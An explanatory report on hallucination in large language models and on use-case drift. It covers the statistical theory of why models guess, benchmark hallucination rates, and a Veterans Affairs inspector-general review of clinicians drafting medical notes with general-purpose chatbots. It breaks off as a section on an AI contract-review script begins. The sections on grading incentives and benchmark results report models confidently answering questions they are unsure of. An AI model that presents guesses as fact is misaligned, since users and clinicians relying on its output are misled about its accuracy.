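# Readiness of AI systems for high-stakes use: hallucination and use-case drift in government and business

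## What hallucination, off-distribution use and use-case drift are

A large language model is a program that produces text from statistical patterns in a very large body of writing. Government offices, law firms, hospitals and companies now use such models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to draft letters, summarise records and answer questions. Much of the output is correct, but some is invented, and the invented parts read just as smoothly as the rest. Such invention is usually called hallucination. Use-case drift is a problem with organisations more than with models. An office tests a system on one kind of work and finds it reliable, and its staff then gradually use it for other work that nobody tested. The two problems tend to occur together, because models often invent things when they lack the facts, and nobody has checked whether they have the facts for the untested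 work.

An imaginary county benefits office gives its front-desk clerks a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, forms and deadlines. The chatbot uses retrieval, which means that software fetches the relevant pages of the office's leaflets and the model answers from them, so a clerk can check the answer against those pages. A clerk reads every answer before passing it on. This is human review, a check by a person before anyone uses the output. Before launch, the office tested the chatbot on 500 past questions and found 98% of the answers correct. It then cleared the chatbot for trained clerks to use on those three topics, with questions typed in English. These tasks, users, inputs and decisions make up the chatbot's approved use.

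### Hallucination, omission and reasoning error

Hallucination is output that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its sources. Suppose a chatbot tells claimants they have 60 days to appeal, when the leaflet it was supplied with gives them 30. Anyone with the leaflet can catch this mistake because the answer contradicts it. Now suppose the chatbot gives a wrong phone number for the local legal-aid clinic, which no leaflet mentions. The error is now about a fact outside the supplied sources, so someone would have to call the number to catch it. Researchers often call the first kind of error intrinsic and the second extrinsic. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical and safety report that accompanies the model, has separate sections for "factual" and "input" hallucinations.

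Faithfulness to the source is different from truth. A chatbot that repeats an out-of-date leaflet is faithful to it but wrong. A chatbot may also add a correct fact that the source doesn't contain, and the clerk has no way to tell that fact from the invented phone number.

An omission is relevant information in the source that the output leaves out. Suppose the leaflet gives people 30 days to appeal, or 60 if they are in hospital, and the chatbot answers "30 days" to a question about a hospital patient. The leaflet supports every word of that answer, so a checker who goes through the output claim by claim will pass it. To find the fault, someone has to start from the leaflet and look for what the answer left out.

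A reasoning error is another kind of failure, in which the model has the right rule and the right income figures but adds the figures up wrongly. The boundary with hallucination is blurry, and researchers draw it in different places. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in their survey *Hallucinations in LLMs*, count logically contradictory output as hallucination, which includes a good deal of bad reasoning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat hallucinations as one special case of error, and their example of an intrinsic hallucination is a miscount. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. For an office, the practical difference is the remedy, since fetching the right document would have prevented the false phone number but would not correct a wrong sum.

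### Why models hallucinate

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech published a statistical explanation of hallucination in September 2025. One part covers pretraining, when developers fit a base model to a huge collection of text, and the other covers post-training, when they adjust that model into a usable assistant.

Take pretraining first, and suppose the text contained no false statement at all. A base model would still produce some, and the argument for this compares writing with judging. Imagine a yes-or-no exam in which half the items are true statements from the training distribution and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can sit this exam, because it assigns a probability to every string. Mark a string "valid" if its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and "invalid" otherwise. The theorem then ties the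 share of falsehoods in the model's own writing to its error rate on the exam:

writing error ≥ 2 × (exam error) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements, usually tiny beside |E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration: how far the share of the model's output above the threshold differs from the share of real text above it.

The factor of two arises because a falsehood that wrongly passes the exam counts for only half of 1/|E| there, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|. A true statement that wrongly fails is one the model seldom writes. If the model is calibrated, the missing probability must go to other statements below the threshold. Too few of these are true to absorb it, so most of it goes to falsehoods. Writing valid text is therefore at least as hard as recognising it.

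Some facts are hard to recognise because they follow no pattern. Birthdays are the standard example, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and skill with language does not help a model narrow them down. To estimate how many such facts a base model will lack, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of observations seen exactly once approximates the probability of meeting something never seen before. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Correction terms lower this bound, but they shrink as the data grow. With a hundred million training examples and good calibration, they lower it by roughly two percentage points, to 18%. With one million, they lower it by about twelve points, which makes the guarantee much weaker.

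In the benefits office, a model is fairly unlikely to make this kind of error about a national eligibility rule that thousands of web pages repeat, but more likely to make it about a branch office's direct phone number that was printed once in an old notice.

The theorem applies to base models that fit their training text well, so it does not show that every AI system must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a program that never hallucinates because it uses only a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. As the formula requires, this program is badly calibrated as a model of human writing, but that would not matter to people using a benefits office. In principle, a model can always abstain, which means declining to answer when it is not sure enough.

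There is some evidence that models carry the information they would need to abstain from questions they cannot answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether ten small open models leaned towards answering or deferring just before the first word of each reply. The lean separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance for every model on every question set. Yet it still pointed towards an answer on an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models. A small add-on classifier that read the relevant internal components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, with a follow-up at 27 to 35 billion, so the result may not hold for the largest commercial systems. It does suggest that hallucination is partly a failure to abstain, in addition to any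 lack of knowledge.

### How grading rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucination after post-training on the tests developers use to measure progress. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.6 points on average. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining, so a developer who tunes a model for such tests tunes it to guess.

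If a wrong answer instead loses 9 points, the same guess earns 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 points on average, while abstaining still earns 0. Guessing then beats abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 90%. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes t the break-even confidence. Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to state the threshold in the instructions of mainstream benchmarks. They doubt that more hallucination tests would help much while the well-known leaderboards still reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its rubric might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details.

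This half of the argument rests on reasoning about incentives, not on an experiment showing that a change in grading reduced hallucination. Retrieval lowers hallucination rates in many studies, but the argument implies that when a system like the benefits chatbot searches and finds no answer, a model tuned on right-or-wrong tests still has a learned tendency to guess.

### How often current models hallucinate

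Published hallucination rates for late-2026 models run from 4% to more than 50%, and much of the spread comes from what each test counts. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests how well models answer questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software from memory, without web search. As of early December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9% or so. The test's official "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, which for the same results is roughly 12 out of 21, or 57%.

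Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest official rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was next at 8%. A low rate means that a model seldom gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one. The rate does not measure how often a model had the right answer, so a model that declined every question would score 0%.

The net score penalises wrong answers, which partly follows what Kalai and colleagues recommend. But the penalty is only one point, so a guess breaks even when it has a 50% chance of being right, and the 60% guess from the example above would still gain 0.2 points on average.

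Better models do not reliably hallucinate less. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured, 67.2%. But the model also attempted 72.6% of the questions it could not get right, compared with 63.6% for Claude Fable 5, and the two effects cancelled out in the net score. Anthropic found the same pattern on its own closed-book questions, where Claude Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones than the model before it. Claude Opus 5 gained 7 points overall on the Artificial Analysis test while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Anthropic's testers also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

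Results look better over a full year. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that when the test began in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores, so an easier test cannot explain the rise from near zero to 67. The fall in Google's hallucination rate from 88% to 4% is only approximate because the two figures come from different versions of the test. Still, a change of that size fits much better with the view that models can be trained to abstain than with the view that hallucination is a fixed property of the technology.

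Recall questions are not much like office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on real ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. A response with any error counts as a hallucination. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It warns that the absolute rates are much higher than users would meet in practice, because the test uses only cases that had already gone wrong. The description does not state whether the models could search the web. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. Fortune also quoted a disclaimer in OpenAI's launch post that each published score is the maximum at any effort setting,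 so an office that runs the model at a cheaper setting may not get the same results.

A hallucination rate can differ several-fold depending on whether it counts claims or responses. For the older GPT-5.2 Thinking, AIGazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows* reported two OpenAI figures: 0.8% of claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. These figures can be consistent, because if errors were independent and each response made seven claims with a 0.8% chance of being wrong, about 5.5% of responses would contain an error. A clerk who passes on whole answers needs the per-response figure.

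The nearest general measure of output that contradicts a supplied document is a leaderboard from Vectara, a company that sells search software. Vectara gives each model a document to summarise, so the test involves no search, and the rate is the share of summaries with content that the document does not support. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026*, a vendor's digest of the May results, lists rates of 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Both models are now out of date, but the comparison with recall is still useful. Opus 4.7 had the worse rate of the two on summaries, yet it had the second-best net score in CodingFleet's comparison on the Artificial Analysis test. Admitting ignorance and sticking to a document are evidently separate skills, and a good score for one is weak evidence about the other. Clinical notes and legal research have their own tests, which give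 different rates.

### Four changes after approval

The office's own test, in which the benefits chatbot scored 98% on 500 questions, is a better guide to the chatbot's error rate than those figures, which don't measure it. The score holds as long as the conditions behind it stay the same, and four things can change them.

In distribution shift, the task stays the same, but the inputs differ from those on which developers trained the system or the office tested it. For example, a factory closes, and the office hears from hundreds of first-time claimants who type long messages on their phones, some in Spanish. They still want to know their deadline. Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift among the causes of error, and give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. The riddle is familiar, but a slightly unusual wording can be rare in training data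 and can lead some models to answer wrongly.

A silent model update happens when the supplier replaces or alters the underlying model without telling the office. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), a study of AI failures by an independent researcher, groups silent updates with shifts in inputs as "model drift", because both change the system's output without any action by the organisation that runs it. They need different checks, though. If the office reruns its 500 questions, it has a fair chance of noticing a silent update, but it won't learn how the system handles the factory workers' messages, which are not among the 500.

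The consequences of errors can change even when the model, the questions and the task stay the same. Suppose 2% of the chatbot's answers are wrong and the clerks catch nine of every ten, so 0.2% of answers reach the public with an error. If the office, short of staff, then lets the chatbot reply to claimants directly, that share rises to 2%. Higher stakes also make errors more harmful, even if the error rate stays the same. For example, a wrong deadline matters more once the office stops accepting late appeals. US federal agencies call the highest-stakes uses "high-impact AI", meaning AI that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, health or safety.

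The task can also change. Use-case drift is a gradual shift in what people use a deployed system for, away from its approved use. For example, a clerk who has had forty good answers about forms pastes in a family's circumstances and asks whether they qualify for housing support. The answer looks sensible, and other clerks start asking similar questions. After six months, 30% of questions are about eligibility. Suppose the chatbot gets 80% of those right. Its overall error rate has then risen from 2% to 7.4% (0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20%), although the model and the leaflets haven't changed and the chatbot still scores 98% on the 500 test questions.

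Finance firms have noticed the same pattern. FINOS's *Model Overreach / Expanded Use*, an entry in an open risk catalogue for financial institutions, describes a tool deployed to help with client communications that staff later use to generate investment advice. FINOS attributes such cases to the false sense of reliability that fluent output creates, and to people's habit of treating the system like a human expert. The clerk's forty good answers were evidence only of how well the system handled questions about forms.

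Eligibility questions also connect use-case drift to hallucination. The leaflets tell people which form to use, but may not say whether a particular family qualifies. When they do not, the chatbot retrieves pages that are related to the question but do not answer it, and it should decline to answer. The 500 test questions all had answers in the leaflets, so the office has never tested whether the chatbot does this.

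Off-distribution use is the use of a system on inputs or tasks unlike those on which anyone has established its performance. Distribution shift and use-case drift can both lead to it, but it can also occur from the first day if an office deploys a system for work that its tests never covered. It is hard to say when drift has begun with a general-purpose chat tool, a chatbot offered for any office task and not built or tested for one profession's work, because its approved use is often so loose that almost nothing falls clearly outside it.

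Many of these failures go unnoticed for a while. Among 36 public incidents that Bajaj verified from court documents, regulatory filings and similar records, 53% were silent, meaning that no monitoring flagged them. Bajaj chose the incidents and could not include failures that nobody discovered, so the percentage should not be generalized to all deployed systems.

### Readiness belongs to a use

A system is ready for a given use when there is adequate evidence that the system, together with its checks, performs well enough in that use for the stakes. A claim that a model "is ready" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the use and who does the checking.

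Suppose the office gains one point from a right answer and loses k points from a wrong one. A chatbot that answers everything is then worth having only if its accuracy is above k/(k + 1). For questions about deadlines, where a clerk can usually repair a mistake, k might be 9. At 98% accuracy, the chatbot would earn an average of 0.98 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.8 points per answer. If it decides on its own whether a family gets housing support, k might be 99, and the same accuracy would lose an average of one point per answer (0.98 − 0.02 × 99 = −1.0). Choosing k requires a judgement about how mistakes affect people's ability to pay for rent and food, and that judgement can't be derived from the model.

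Kalai and colleagues thought it impractical for makers of general benchmarks to set penalties by real harm, because the harm depends on the application and its users. An office that deploys one chatbot knows both, but it may not know how accurate the chatbot is in the new use. In the example, the office has measured only the 98%, and the 80% is an assumption.

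## Veterans Affairs chatbots used to draft clinical notes

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for about nine million veterans. In 2025, some of its clinicians were using two general-purpose chat tools to draft notes for patients' medical records. VA had not put either tool through the tests it requires for clinical AI, and it had no way to count the notes. The fullest account is VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). VA OIG is the department's Office of Inspector General, a watchdog that works independently of VA's managers. Its reviewers started in October 2025, warned VA of a patient safety risk in January 2026 and published the full report on June 11. (The AI script that VA used to review contracts is a separate case.)

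### What staff used the chatbots for

VA built one of the tools, VA GPT, itself. The other, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, is a commercial product that VA provides to all its staff. VA cleared both for use with patient information, but that clearance doesn't establish which tasks they do well enough. One VA AI leader told the reviewers that the two tools "are not purpose-built as clinical solutions."

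To draft a note, a clinician pastes clinical information, such as a visit transcript, into the chatbot and adds a prompt with instructions for the note. The clinician can then copy the result into the patient's record. Neither tool could search the web at the time of the review, so any medical knowledge the model added from its training data could be out of date.

The reviewers could not find out how many clinicians used chatbots this way. They found partial evidence in an app that two employees had built so that colleagues could share prompts. It held 135 prompts, and the reviewers classed 79 of them as clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising patient care and 6 for other purposes. Staff chose what to upload, so this 59% share can't be applied to all chatbot use. For example, a clerk who asks a chatbot to shorten an email has little reason to share the prompt. The app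 was on a site run by the department's own AI team, so the clinical use was fairly open.

Some news reports put the number of users at more than 15,000. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026), an article on a small commentary site, traces that figure to two Microsoft Teams discussion sites, which had 10,997 and 4,835 active users over 90 days. Adding them counts anyone active on both sites twice, and people can discuss AI without drafting notes with it. According to Oliverio's *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems* (2026), VA's own AI inventory shows that more than 50,000 staff use commercial AI products, including Copilot Chat. That total also includes users of products such as Grammarly, and it covers every kind of work.

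It is unclear whether this was use-case drift, because VA had not defined which clinical uses were permissible and its guidance on the appropriate use of VA GPT in clinical settings was still a draft. Meanwhile, its AI offices encouraged clinical use with tip sheets, regular presentations and instructions for writing clinical documentation with VA GPT. With this official help, staff used general office tools for clinical work, which was off-distribution use because VA had not evaluated how the tools performed there. Drift is plausible too, but nobody can document it because VA did not measure clinical use at the start or later.

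### How often drafted notes are wrong

VA OIG had no error rate for VA's own tools, so it cited a published study of similar work. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write notes from transcripts of primary-care consultations. Its 18 experiments each used a different prompt or workflow and covered 25 consultations, producing 450 notes with 12,999 sentences.

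Two doctors, from a pool of 50, checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and marked unsupported sentences as hallucinations. They also marked clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that were missing from the note as omissions. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

The doctors found hallucinations in 191 note sentences (1.5%), and 84 of these (44%) were major. The notes left out 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.5%), and 286 of these omissions (17%) were major. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. This is true per error, but the average note had about 0.64 major omissions, more than three times the 0.19 major hallucinations. A clinician who reads only the draft is also less likely to notice an omission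 than a hallucination.

VA OIG quotes the 1.5% without a unit, and a reader could easily take it to mean that 1.5% of notes contain a hallucination. The rate is per sentence. For major hallucinations it is 84 in 12,999, or about 0.65%. If errors occur independently, the chance that a 40-sentence note contains at least one major hallucination is

1 − (1 − 0.0065)^40 ≈ 0.23

or about 23%, before anyone reviews the note. If the clinician then catches nine of every ten, roughly one note in 40 still goes into the record with a major hallucination. Independence is a generous simplification. A muddled passage in a transcript may well produce several errors at once, in which case the same number of errors would fall in fewer notes. The notes in the experiment were also shorter, at 29 sentences on average, for which the same calculation gives 17%.

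In 56 of the 191 hallucinations, the note contradicted what someone had said in the consultation, for example by recording a symptom as absent when the patient had reported it. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan section of the note, which often contains instructions for colleagues or the patient.

The averages also conceal very large differences between prompts and workflows. These are the results for four of the set-ups:

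| Set-up (25 notes each) | Major hallucinations | Major omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 |
| Model extracts facts first, then writes the note | 25 | 47 |
| Revised structured prompt with detailed style rules | 1 | 10 |
| Fixed output format with refined writing rules | 2 | 0 |

Extracting the facts first produced six times as many major hallucinations as the plain structured prompt, even though it seems like a sensible precaution. This is probably the study's most important result for VA, because its staff were writing and sharing their own prompts, which VA did not evaluate centrally. A clinician could not tell whether a colleague's popular prompt was more like the second row or the third. Even the good results are imprecise, since one major hallucination in 25 notes is consistent with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 20% of notes.

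Asgari and colleagues tested a 2023 version of GPT-4, not VA GPT or Copilot Chat, and newer models may do better. All six people listed on the preprint worked at Tortus AI, a London company whose own note-writing system the study describes, so they had an interest in a good result. Other researchers have found far more errors. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting research on medical summaries, gives published hallucination rates ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%. The figure that VA OIG quoted is at the bottom of that range. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

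Clinicians make mistakes in their notes too. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate of one error and four omissions per human-written note, while the 450 AI-generated notes in their own study averaged 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions, though the two studies may have counted errors differently. It is quite possible that a well-prompted chatbot writes notes as accurate as a doctor's, but VA had not measured whether its chatbots did.

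### The federal test for high-impact AI

The rules that could have required such a measurement come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies. OMB's *Memo 25-21*, usually cited as M-25-21 and dated April 3, 2025, makes its minimum safeguards compulsory only for AI systems labeled high-impact.

AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on areas such as civil rights, access to government services, or human health and safety. OMB presumes that AI used for certain purposes, including patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment, is high-impact when it is a principal basis for the decision. An agency can decide that a particular use in one of these categories is not high-impact, but an official must notify the agency's chief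 AI officer in writing. A use can be high-impact even with human oversight.

An agency must follow seven minimum practices for each high-impact use. Before deployment, it tests the system in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes and completes an impact assessment. Someone not involved in the development reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. After deployment, the agency monitors the system for harm, trains its operators and provides suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, it gives affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, and it collects feedback from users and the public. Agencies often cannot see a commercial model's inner workings, but OMB tells them to test it anyway, for instance by sending it questions and examining the answers. Asgari and colleagues studied GPT-4 in much the same way.

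OMB also anticipated use-case drift, though it does not use the term. Monitoring must be able to detect changes in the context of use. A "significant modification" includes a significant change in a system's context, scope or purpose of use, even if the software stays the same. An impact assessment must set out how the agency will reassess the system after such a change. But these duties begin only once a system has the label. If a tool starts as office software and moves into clinical work, there is no impact assessment to redo and no required monitoring that would reveal the move. The chief AI officer may reconsider the label at any time, but first has to learn that the use has changed.

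OMB gave agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document the practices for their high-impact uses, and told them to stop any use that did not comply. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it, although the agency must still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out where possible. The chief AI officer may also waive a practice for a specific system if following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

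Agencies reported 445 high-impact uses for 2025, 215 of them at VA (Government Executive, 2026). After the April deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. Some had, others had reclassified uses or still had steps to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline altogether. FedScoop listed VA among the agencies that had met the requirements. This is consistent with what VA OIG reported in June, because the deadline applied only to uses that an agency had labelled high-impact.

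Agencies still disagree about which AI uses count as high-impact, and FedScoop found substantial variation in what they disclose as such. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring policy, advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category. Yet OMB lists pre-employment screening as a presumed high-impact purpose. A high compliance rate may therefore partly reflect a narrow reading of what the rules cover.

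### Same task, different label

Ambient AI Scribe, another VA tool, listens to a clinical visit and drafts a note for the medical record. VA classified it as "rights- and safety-impacting" AI, OMB's earlier category, in 2024 and as high-impact in 2025. The pilot began in October 2025 at ten medical centers, according to ExecutiveBiz. VA might have been able to use the pilot exemption, but VA OIG found that the department applied the safeguards. The high-impact label obliges VA to check the scribe's accuracy, but it isn't evidence that the scribe is accurate.

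Copilot Chat was available to every VA employee without those safeguards. A clinician who pasted in a transcript and asked for a visit note got much the same output as a colleague using the scribe. VA OIG found that most of the shared clinical prompts had a similar function.

One likely explanation is that VA classified products rather than tasks. Anyone can compare a scribe's single purpose with OMB's definition, but a chatbot for any office task has no particular purpose to compare. Federal reporting rules may have reinforced this approach. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to list their AI use cases individually but to report certain widely used commercial AI in consolidated form. In Oliverio's account of the VA inventory, Copilot Chat is among the products for support tasks such as drafting documents and summarising reports. That description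 is broad enough to include clinical notes, but it doesn't distinguish their risks from those of routine memos.

Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* reports that VA's inventory listed 367 AI uses, 215 of them high-impact and 152 not. Agencies could also mark a use as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". VA put nothing in that category, so the inventory contains no sign of a formal decision that the chatbots' clinical use fell short of the high-impact test.

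The high-impact label can affect what an agency knows about a system. One of VA's high-impact systems fills in parts of the toxic exposure forms that claims processors complete. According to Oliverio, VA reports that the system is 98.12% accurate and has been used on more than 181,000 forms. VA OIG could not even find out how many clinical notes had been drafted with the chatbots.

### The argument over safeguards

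VA's AI leaders told the reviewers that the chatbots were like search engines and stressed each user's responsibility. A hospital does not run a safety trial before its doctors look something up online, and a doctor who acts on a bad search result is responsible for doing so. After the January warning, a VA official told Nextgov/FCW that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that the appropriate VA staff always make patient care decisions.

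The leaders had also put fast access to the tools ahead of safeguards that they considered impractical. They could point to OMB's M-25-21, which directs agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements that inhibit innovation". One leader said the guidance was to minimise such oversight and push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level. This approach has some merit, because a general-purpose tool has too many possible uses for any office to test them all in advance, and a doctor who has just seen the patient is better placed than a committee to spot an invented symptom.

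VA OIG called the search-engine analogy flawed. A search engine finds links to websites, while a chatbot combines and transforms its sources into new text, such as a record entry drafted from a transcript. A doctor who follows a link can see who wrote the page and judge it accordingly. But if a drafted note falsely states that the patient has no allergies, the doctor has to remember the visit or reread the transcript to catch the error.

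Another problem with the argument from user responsibility is that it applies equally to the scribe. Clinicians are also responsible for the scribe's drafts, yet VA decided that the scribe needed testing and monitoring. If clinician review is a sufficient safeguard for the chatbots, VA needs a reason why it is insufficient for the scribe, and the search-engine analogy does not provide one. Review also takes time. In October 2026, a technology official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). That was a different department, but a safeguard that relies on careful reading is vulnerable wherever staff are short of time.

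VA OIG acknowledged that the leader's view was consistent with the memo's call to cut bureaucracy. But the memo also requires risk management in proportion to the anticipated risk, and VA OIG judged that the leaders had not considered how staff were actually using the chatbots. The memo's wording on delegation is also narrower than the leader's summary. OMB wants agencies to enable "trained and accountable agency officials at the lowest appropriate level" to assess and accept risk for AI use cases. That wording fits a manager who approves a use better than a nurse who tries out a prompt.

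The hardest question is whether a drafted note is a "principal basis" for any decision. VA could reasonably argue that it is not one for decisions made during the visit, because the doctor makes them and the note only records them. But other clinicians use the record later. If a draft wrongly states that a patient has no penicillin allergy, and another doctor prescribes from the record three months later, the chatbot's sentence becomes a basis for treatment by someone who never saw the chat. Whether it is a *principal* basis is still debatable. VA OIG did not settle the point, but it recommended that VA evaluate whether to adapt the scribe's safeguards for the chatbots.

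VA OIG similarly judged that its own use of AI for the report was not high-impact because, it said, its inspectors do not use AI as the principal basis for decisions. Its team used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence, with prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, and checked the output against the source material. VA's clinicians were relying on the same distinction between supporting a decision and making one, but their prompts had not been evaluated.

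### No mention of AI in the safety reports

VA learns about harm to patients mainly through the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, in which staff record medical errors and near misses. VA shares the system with the Defense Health Agency, part of the Department of Defense. It receives about 180,000 reports a year. VA OIG searched the system for any mention of AI and found none.

That search could find a chatbot's error only if the clinician missed it and someone noticed its effect on a patient. That person would then have to trace the problem to the note, find out that a chatbot drafted it, and say so in the report. VA cannot identify records that staff created with AI, so even a careful investigator may be unable to tell that a chatbot was involved. The reporting form also made staff less likely to record a chatbot's role, because its list of causes had no entry for AI. The AI lead at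 VA's National Center for Patient Safety told the reviewers that a safety manager may file an incident under a category based on the patient's outcome and never identify the chatbot's role.

Suppose chatbot errors had contributed to 100 reported incidents, and each report had a 1% chance of mentioning AI. The chance that a search finds nothing is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. If each report had only a 0.1% chance of mentioning AI, that figure rises to about 90%. An empty result would therefore be unsurprising whether the chatbots were harmless or had contributed to dozens of incidents. Even if the search had found ten cases, VA could not have calculated a rate, because it did not know how many notes the chatbots had drafted.

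VA had some warning of this gap. In 2025, the patient safety center asked the Defense Health Agency to add AI to the list of causes, but no formal decision followed. The center told the reviewers it had managed only one meeting on AI with the office responsible for digital health. VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the January warning, concluded that VA's health administration had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI.

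Federal record-keeping rules may not help much with tracing. In August 2026, the National Archives advised agencies that they don't have to follow those rules when using AI for "personal convenience" (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). Drafting a clinical note probably doesn't count as personal convenience. But an agency that deletes its personal-convenience chats also loses the prompt logs, which are some of the more direct evidence of what people use a tool for.

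### What VA promised for April 2027

The Under Secretary for Health, who heads VA's health administration, agreed to two of VA OIG's three recommendations and accepted "in principle" the other, on defining permissible clinical uses. The target date for all three is April 2027, a year after OMB's deadline for labelled systems.

By then, VA plans to issue guidance on how staff may use general-purpose AI in clinical work, with technical controls to enforce it and penalties for misuse. Tools used in clinical contexts are to undergo performance assessments before deployment, impact assessments and continued monitoring, and their users are to get training for the specific use. These requirements come close to OMB's minimum practices, although VA did not commit to labelling the chatbots high-impact. VA also promised to keep an updated list of the tools the guidance covers and to include AI risks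 in its patient safety programs.

The earliest progress has been on patient safety. By the June report, the safety center had gained representation on VA's AI assessment subcommittee, and VA had added the center's material to the support documents for upcoming AI products. The center was also working with the Defense Health Agency on an AI category for the next update of the reporting system and planned a campaign to teach staff to recognise and report AI-related incidents. A new category would make these incidents easier to record, but staff would still need to know that a chatbot had written the text.

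Some of the officials behind these plans have left. Bureaucracy Times reported in November 2026 that the under secretary who signed VA's response had resigned effective July 6, and that VA's chief technology and AI officer had announced his departure in March. Their successors did not make these commitments, but the work may continue because the plans assign most of it to committees.

VA meanwhile plans to expand the labelled tool, Ambient AI Scribe, gradually after pilots it considers successful, as Robles (2026) reported in September in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*. The planned expansion covers more than 130 medical centers, according to ExecutiveBiz. Abridge won a place on a $775.7 million contract for such software, according to Pennic (2026) in *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract*. Clinicians who have a scribe will have less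 reason to paste transcripts into a chatbot, so the expansion could move much of the note-drafting into a monitored system before the new guidance arrives.

Since the review, VA has enabled web search in Copilot Chat, which may make its medical information more current. Web search also makes the tool more attractive for questions about diagnosis and treatment, which come much closer to OMB's definition of high-impact use than drafting a note does.

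## The AI script that reviewed Veterans Affairs contracts

Some months before the inspector general began looking into the chatbots, VA had used a language model to help decide which of its contracts to cancel. The model ran inside a script by Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government. He joined VA on March 17, 2025, and worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that President Trump created in January 2025 and Elon Musk ran at the time. A February executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts. ProPublica obtained the code and some of its results, and reported on June 6 that Lavingia had finished the first version on his second day, using AI to help write it. The script labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning that VA could cancel them.

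### How the script worked

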